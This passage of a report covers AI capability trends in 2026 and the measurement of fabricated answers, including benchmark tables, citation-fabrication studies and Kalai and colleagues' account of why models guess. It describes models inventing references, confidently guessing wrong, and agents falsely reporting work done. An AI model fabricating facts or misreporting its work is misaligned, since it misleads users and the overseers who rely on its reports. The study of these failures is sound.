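Over a year, that is about one doubling without written reasoning and two with reasoning, tools and scaffolds all available. Roughly half of the agents' doublings would then have come from models getting better at answering immediately, and the other half from those three additions. This split is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and because training a model to reason at length may also improve its immediate answers. Even so, the figure without written reasoning doubled about every year, when it should have changed little if researchers had only been removing obstacles.

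The researchers' median forecast was that the horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) The UK's AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes, on maths problems only. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3 minutes.

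The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail a set of imaginary long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks, so the results don't show where the model begins to fail. A curve fitted to the real results for short-answer questions gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes and could have been as high as five hours.

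A reader objected that the assumption conflicted with the fitted curve and asked what other evidence supported it. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail long versions of them. They conceded that the method was "not super principled".

Other ways of analyzing the data give shorter horizons. Excluding the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes. Across the 16 benchmarks that could each support a separate horizon, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. But both methods discard the tasks on which Astra did best, so they probably understate its progress.

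Raw scores leave little doubt that the progress was real. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, by an average of 19.5 percentage points over the whole set. The biggest gains were on tasks that call for several steps in sequence. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 the score rose from 28% to 92%, on causal reasoning from 44% to 100%, and on competition maths from 39% to 77%. (The researchers used a stricter prompt for Astra and sampled one answer per question instead of eight, but thought neither change mattered much.)

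The forecast was therefore too low. It was for a 7-minute horizon by 2028, and even an 8-minute horizon would have arrived more than a year before then. That lead is large enough to count as a capability jump if the trend is reliable. The trend may not be reliable, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from under a minute to about an hour.

Astra's gain came suddenly, as Aschenbrenner would have expected. But it appeared with written reasoning switched off and no tools, which counts against his argument, because better use of thinking time can't directly explain it. The model itself had improved, through a larger base model, better training or both, and the tests don't show which.

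In one small experiment, appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition maths question raised Astra's score by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation the model performs while processing them. On one test of strategic reasoning, though, shorter runs of numbers made the answers worse.

### Scaffolds and token budgets in 2026

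Scaffolds can still make a large difference to a strong model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported Astra's scores on two scaffolds on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard scaffold, which treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

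The model was the same, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. If the foundation had published the lower score in June and the higher one in September, the difference would have looked like a large jump in capability. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models or following a trend, while the other shows what a user could get from this model on this kind of task. Both scores come from one benchmark, so they don't show how much a better scaffold would help with other tasks, such as a week of software work.

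The number of tokens an agent may use has a similar effect. In its main set of cybersecurity tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that these limits keep conditions constant over the years but understate what the models can do. Without the token cap, the best models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

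AISI also tests agents on simulated attacks on small company networks, one of them 32 steps long, giving them up to 100 million tokens. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit, and that recent models benefited most from larger token budgets. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Extra computation helps an agent that can recover from its mistakes much more than one that gets stuck after a few minutes, so the gain from a larger budget depends on the agent's earlier training.

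### Whether there have been jumps

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that two lines with a bend between them fit the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 better than a single straight line does. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster.

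The date and size of the change are both uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The analysis also assumes one sharp bend, though Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. The index also has no natural unit. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

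Epoch's table of scores can also be used to check for sudden jumps, as distinct from a faster trend. A line through the nine record scores set before September 2024 rises by about 8 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, was about five months ahead of the line. The full o1 scored 142 in December, when the line was at 135, so it was more than ten months ahead.

That passes the test of a six-month lead within a few months. It is less clear whether it lies outside the normal scatter, because the gap of 7 points is only slightly larger than the 6.5 points by which GPT-3.5 beat the same line in 2022, and the early scores are imprecise. The arrival of reasoning models is therefore a borderline jump on this index. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points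 a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combination of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the later data. On the first three measures, a separate line for reasoning models did best. That line began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

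WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a program can check the answer.

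Epoch couldn't confirm that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, because within the same few months developers increased reinforcement learning, allowed more computation per answer and began to produce models that write out their reasoning. These changes also depend on one another, since a model has to learn to reason at length before it can use the extra computation. Measuring the effect of each would require training several versions of one model, which outsiders can't do with the record-setting models.

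The best candidate for a second jump is in AISI's cybersecurity test results. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is dropped from the data. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

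Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how far ahead of the trend the model is. AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long most of its tasks take. The results make a jump in this field likely but don't establish its size.

A jump can also happen between releases, so dating progress by product launches would miss it. AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, and it became the first model to complete both simulated network attacks, including one that no earlier model had solved.

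### Whether gains from reinforcement learning will slow

If reinforcement learning drove the faster growth since 2024, that growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, argues this and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning compared with the main training run, so they could multiply it many times over while adding little to total training. They can't keep doing this once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of the total.

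If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much of it adds 9% to the total. If it takes 10%, a tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and if it takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. According to research cited in the post, training compute has historically grown by a factor of three to four each year, so the last of these increases would take more than a year of normal growth, and the other two much less.

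On this account, time horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months, but agents would keep what they had gained. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leaves them with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given. The forum commenter Popst makes a similar argument and adds that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools were any real help to researchers. If so, AI's contribution to its own development can't have started the acceleration.

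Readers of the post thought they already saw a slowdown in METR's 80% horizon. One described a flat stretch after GPT-4, rapid improvement while reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3 came out in April 2025. Others noted that the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown and that measurement noise might be inflating the latest 50% results. AISI's own fit to METR's 80% figures suggests otherwise, with a doubling time of 4.2 months for models since o1-preview, and 4 months when Mythos Preview is included.

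The other evidence from 2026 doesn't show a slowdown either. Epoch's index was still rising in a straight line in September, AISI's cyber results were above trend, and Astra's horizon without written reasoning was far above the forecast. But the cyber suite and METR's tasks are both close to their ceilings. Under the argument, the slowdown might also not appear until 2027, so it is too early to say whether the prediction is right.

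Growth could also continue because developers might put more into larger base models as reinforcement learning becomes expensive, or because AI systems might speed up the research itself. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, a steady trend in published results could hide falling returns from reinforcement learning, because faster research would make up the difference.

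## Measuring fabricated answers and how fast they have declined

Fabrication has no widely used scale comparable to the time horizon for autonomy. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family have had hallucination rates as low as about 1% without looking anything up. On HalluHard, a harder test from February 2026, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on had a rate of 65%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, which don't contradict each other.

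A fabrication rate depends on how obscure the questions are, whether the model can search the web, what the testers accept as support for a claim, and which total they divide by. Changing any one of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "This model hallucinates 5% of the time" without the name of the test.

### Three measures from one set of answers

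The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one of the best-known tests, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They test what a model knows without looking anything up. Web search can fill gaps, but a model has to know enough to search for the right thing. A model that doesn't recognise "MCP", a standard for connecting models to tools, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user meant Model Context Protocol.

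A model can answer a question correctly, wrongly or in part, or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis turns the results into three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Declining costs nothing.

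If c is the percentage of all questions that a model gets right and w the percentage that it gets wrong, then:

hallucination rate = w / (100 − c)

net score = c − w

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, answering 57% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 20, so it answered 37% wrong. It declined or partially answered the remaining 6%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 43% of responses that weren't correct, was therefore 86%.

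When GPT-5.5 failed to get a question right, 86% of the time it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. This doesn't mean that most of what it says is false. Of the questions it answered outright, it got 39% wrong, and the questions are meant to be hard.

The table gives the same breakdown for other models. Artificial Analysis publishes two of the figures in each row. The rest are calculated from those two, so rounding could put some of the calculated figures off by a few points.

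| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

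A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering almost no questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have ranked fourth when the benchmark launched, because only three models scored above zero.

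### The leading score since November 2025

Claude 4.1 Opus led at the launch in November 2025, with a net score of 4.8. By late April 2026 the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 33, and by early September it was GPT-6 Astra, with 44. The top score rose 39 points in less than ten months, with most of the gain in the first five. Three scores are too few to fit a trend, so we can't tell from them whether any one release was a capability jump.

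In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. In the November *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The rise from 44 to 54 isn't a ten-point gain, because the two versions have different sets of questions. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 scores three points higher.

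Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions, and developers could train on them, but the results show little sign of distortion. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and on average the models did no better on the public ones.

Of the two Anthropic models on version 1, Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers was only 7 points lower, and its hallucination rate was 25 points higher. The gains seem to have come from much greater knowledge, because Fable 5.1 was more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Whether this is a large improvement, a modest one or a step backwards depends on the measure.

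Gemini 4 Carbon has a very different profile. It gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but only about a quarter as many wrong, because it declines far more often. Which of them is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, so that a model's value to its user is c − kw. The two models are then equally good when:

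68 − 22k = 59 − 5k

This gives a k of about 0.5. The net score sets k to 1, which favours Carbon. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, k is 0, so Fable 5.1 would be the better choice. For questions about drug doses, k is far above 1, so Carbon would be much the better choice.

Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate than Carbon, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. To miss the top three with a rate that low, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

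### Conversations that require sources

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions with one right answer, but people often want an explanation with sources, and then ask about something in the reply. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test this kind of use, with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads each reply and writes a natural follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

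A judge, also built on a language model, splits the replies into single claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. Checking only that the source exists would miss the second kind of error. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as evidence that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

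For programming, the judge marks whole replies instead of individual claims. A reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The averages below therefore combine shares of claims with the share of programming replies.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
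| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average rate of fabricated answers, from 60% to 30%, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Opus 4.5's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal answers got slightly worse with search.

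For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report bad references and unsupported content separately. Search cut GPT-5.2's bad references from 28% of claims to 6%, but its unsupported content fell only from 74% to 52%. For Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 39% to 7% and unsupported content from 84% to 30%. Even with search, both models had several times as many unsupported claims as bad references.

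Part of this is a tool problem, because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic sources more often than GPT-5.2 did, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. This difference probably explains some of the gap between them, so Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because its sources were easier to read.

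The fabrications that remain after a web search also take the most work to catch, because somebody has to read the source. The two postgraduates who checked the judge's work needed around ten hours for a little over 120 claims. The judge agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the content, so small differences between models in unsupported content don't mean much.

On HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 65% for GPT-5 with reasoning, released in August 2025, to 54% for GPT-5.2, released about four months later. More thinking time reduced the rate less reliably. On legal questions, Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different references at its highest reasoning effort and 734 at its lowest, but its hallucination rate hardly changed, so a longer reply probably contained more fabrications. Rates also rose over the three turns of conversation in fields other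 than programming, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes.

### Two studies of invented references

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether invented references are still a serious problem.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original tests, from 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented references for the best current models as at or approaching zero.

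Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when a trend line fitted across the models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. For invented references, the original effect was 55%, so the finding counts as expired once the trend line falls to 11%, a rate people would still notice. The effect can also remain strong in individual models.

By this standard 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes a report in Nature, says that the expired behaviours lasted about 16 months on average after publication. That average excludes the other 28 findings, which were still visible to some degree, so it is too optimistic as a forecast for a newly reported fault. The sample may also lean towards faults that fade quickly, since developers have good reason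 to fix the widely cited ones. The study appeared as a blog post without peer review.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, reported a much less encouraging result in September. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier without web search. A program looked for each title in four indexes of published research, and people checked the close matches. Across all the models, 55% of the responses named a paper that doesn't seem to exist. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

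The designs of the two studies explain a good deal of the gap:

- A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, and it can choose well-known works. A model filling a gap in a biomedical passage has to find a paper that fits one particular sentence.
- Fifty of the 69 biomedical passages had carried a fabricated reference in print. Whoever wrote those passages may have found no real paper to cite, so the sample probably contains unusually hard cases. Topaz and colleagues checked that uneven sampling hadn't distorted the results, but their check kept the same mix of passages and so doesn't settle this.
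- The biomedical study excluded search, which removed most of the bad references in HalluHard.
- The newest model in the biomedical study dates from May 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out later.

A small experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the first of these explanations. They asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models often declined to answer questions about the made-up items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually come across some trace of an obscure paper, which is enough to make a guess worthwhile but too little to get it right.

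In the Stanford study, Queen and Zou similarly list fabrications in niche fields and invented software package names among the problems that have lessened but not disappeared. The two studies suggest that the newest models seldom invent references when they can cite familiar papers. They don't show that a model can reliably name from memory the one paper that supports an obscure claim. Only running the same models on both sets of prompts would show how much each difference in the studies' designs affects the results.

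Even within the biomedical study, which model fabricates least depends on whether the rate is calculated over all responses or only those that supply a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest share, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did supply a reference, it made one up 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in 13.0% of its responses and hardly ever declined.

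Sonnet 4.5 also made errors that the fabrication rate does not count. When it named a real paper with a working identifier, its author list was correct only 29% of the time, and the wrong lists usually included invented coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of completely correct references, at only 54.6%.

Meanwhile, invented references in published papers have multiplied. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 alone cite 146,932 that don't exist. An earlier audit of biomedical papers, led by Topaz, found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

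Both audits found the steep rise, but their totals differ widely. Topaz's team flagged only 4,046 references over three years, though both audits covered about 2.5 million papers. Yin's sample includes preprints from many fields, which may explain part of the difference, but neither count is a reliable estimate of the whole problem.

The number of invented references in published papers can rise even as models improve. If ten times as many authors use language models and the models fabricate half as often, the number still goes up fivefold. Papers also take months to appear, and many authors don't use the newest models, a point Topaz made in response to the Stanford study, according to UA.News.

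### Whether general ability predicts factual reliability

On several tests, stronger models fabricate less. In HalluHard, the average rate falls from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and it also falls with size across Anthropic's three model sizes. In the biomedical study, the smallest model from each developer supplied the fewest references that Topaz and colleagues could verify.

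The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't follow this pattern. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had the lowest rate, at under 30%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, but their rates were more than three times as high.

Rearranging the earlier formula helps to explain why. If r is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is:

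w = (100 − c) × r

A model can therefore make fewer errors by answering more questions correctly, which raises c, or by declining more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, which lowers r. General ability predicts c fairly well but r poorly.

Even the link with c depends on what "general ability" means. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation. Release date made almost no difference, even though reasoning has improved so fast that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on some general benchmarks. If factual recall had improved as fast, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a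 month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem but has to store a fact. If the founding year of an obscure museum could be any of 500 years, storing it takes about nine bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512. Earlier research estimates that a model can hold two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so this date fills at least two or three parameters, and better training can't compress it much further.

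A small new model can therefore reason as well as an older, larger one and still know far fewer facts. It will face more questions it can't answer from memory, and to avoid fabricating answers it will need to search or decline. Li's test doesn't measure how often a model declines, because it counts both wrong answers and refusals as not knowing.

Developers seem able to change r without changing the size of the model. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. If GPT-5.5 had matched that rate and kept its accuracy of 57%, it would have answered 17% of the remaining 43% of questions wrong, or about 7% of all questions instead of 37%. Its net score would have been 50 instead of 20, well ahead of the leader's 33. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that guesses less also loses some lucky correct answers. Most tests give no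 credit for declining to answer, so developers have had little incentive to make models guess less.

This supports the first link in the chain from research to useful work, since training could cut false statements sharply within a single release. But that training wouldn't give the model any new facts. An agent that answers "I don't know" still needs to find the fact, and net scores on short questions don't measure whether it will.

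They also don't cover false reports of work done, the kind of fabrication that matters most in agents. Artificial Analysis has started to check finished work for fabrication in a test where agents draft legal documents from case files. It says a document with a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

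## Why models fabricate, and what training can change

The best models still answer many questions wrongly when they could simply decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this in two stages. In its first long training run, on ordinary text, a model learns to produce plausible statements whether or not it has the facts. Developers then judge it with tests on which "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess, so they have little reason to remove the guessing in later training.

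### Facts that follow no pattern

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model that has read a million of them still can't work out the next person's, but it has learned what a sentence giving a birthday looks like. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

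Kalai and colleagues' proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them in a set that is half true statements and half random errors. Any language model can classify these statements if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The proof shows that the model's own rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on the set. For a birthday the model has never seen, the classifier does little better than chance, so the bound is high.

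For facts of this kind, the bound depends on the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples and at least k possible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is about 12 points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. If 20% of a billion examples are birthdays that appear only once and δ is zero, the model gives a false date at least about 19% of the time.

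Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen, even though it could memorise the ones it saw once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, including 20 species seen only once, can expect about one in five of the next sightings to be a new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the right answer to each question is random, is unrelated to the other answers, and can be written in only one way. Real text is messier, which would probably raise the error rate.

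The term δ measures calibration in a narrow sense. Statements that the model rates above the threshold make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between those shares. People who write about a birthday usually give the date, and seldom write that they don't know it. A model that reproduces those proportions will also give dates for people it has never read about. The first training run pushes δ towards zero, because any difference leaves an easy way to improve the model's predictions.

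A model can fall below the bound by departing from those proportions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never fabricates. They therefore consider fabrication inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training.

The bound doesn't explain every fabrication. Authors and publishers mention a published paper in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in the Nature version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some errors come from a poor method instead of a missing fact. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there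 are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. Reasoning can fix a poor method, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit.

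OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three, as the percentage correct minus the penalty times the percentage wrong.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
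| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

This shows that an accuracy leaderboard can rank the less trustworthy model higher. The claim that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess so much rests on an argument about incentives rather than on this result. The incentive can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy.

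### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth, on average:

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the test designer sets:

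L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.) The model should give an answer that is 80% likely to be right, since the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, but decline at 70%, where the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

Penalizing errors is an old idea from school exams. The new part is telling the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on drug doses. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. But users seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues concede. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that retrieve documents before they answer, and it doesn't tell them the penalty because it aims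 to measure how they behave as sold. Its penalty for an error is 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%.

In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how their answers to SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would be scored. They offered credit for declining rather than a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentives. If "I don't know" earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% confident, just as it would with a penalty of 1 for errors. Stating that rule raised GPT-5's score, converted to the penalty scale, from 5 to 18 out of 100, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models could therefore adjust to the stakes without new training. But when the credit for declining was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four were still so overconfident that they scored below zero on the penalty scale, worse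 than if they had declined every question.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Journalists and researchers have cited a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues as proof that fabrication can never be stopped. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version but argue that it has no practical importance.

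The theorem's proof uses a technique called diagonalization. Every language model is a computer program, and all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, as can all possible questions. The proof then uses a contrived definition of truth, in which an acceptable answer to question n is anything that none of the first n programs would output. Program 7 is therefore wrong on question 7 and every question after it. Every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onward, whatever its training data or design, so every language model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

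This proves that at least one such perverse truth exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model will get birthdays or court cases wrong. The construction must also count "I don't know" as unacceptable on infinitely many questions, since otherwise a program that always declined to answer would never fail. OpenAI makes a related argument that fabrication isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

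Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of a fabrication as close to zero as we like, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. Both theorems can hold because an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. If people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time and so on, there are infinitely many questions after the 20th, but together they come up about one time in a million.

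The conditions are severe because the training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. The program in the proof just memorises the examples and returns a blank when it meets a new question. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, it would need more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues use the program to show that when real models fabricate, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in a law of computation. They don't recommend it as a way to build a chatbot.

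That fits the singleton bound. With so much data, nearly everything a user might ask would have appeared many times and the singleton rate would approach zero, but real training text is far from that point.

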